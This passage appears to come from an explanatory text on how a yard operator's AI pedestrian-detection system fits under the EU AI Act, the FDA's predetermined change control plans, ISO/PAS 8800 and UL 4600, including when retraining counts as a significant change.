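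According to Legal 500, a high-risk system introduced before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with exceptions for public authorities. Retraining the same model on winter frames may not count, but replacing the camera and the model together might. The Digital Omnibus also amended the EU's Machinery Regulation, which may cover the yard's vehicles, so the operator would need to check which rules apply to them.

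US law lets medical device makers get some future updates approved in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

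The yard isn't subject to this system, but it could adopt the principle. Its plan might allow retraining on data from new weather, with the same cameras and model design, and require each retrained version to pass a release test of a fixed size. A version that also reads road signs would then need a full new assessment. Setting the acceptance limits before anyone sees the new version's results makes them harder to relax under pressure to release.

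ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles from initial requirements to monitoring in operation. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. UL 4600 covers autonomous products and requires a safety case supported by evidence, including indicators that developers track after deployment. It doesn't set a universal pass mark, so the yard would still have to justify its own limit of 1 in 100 missed pedestrians. Neither document is law in itself, but a regulator or customer can require a company to follow it.
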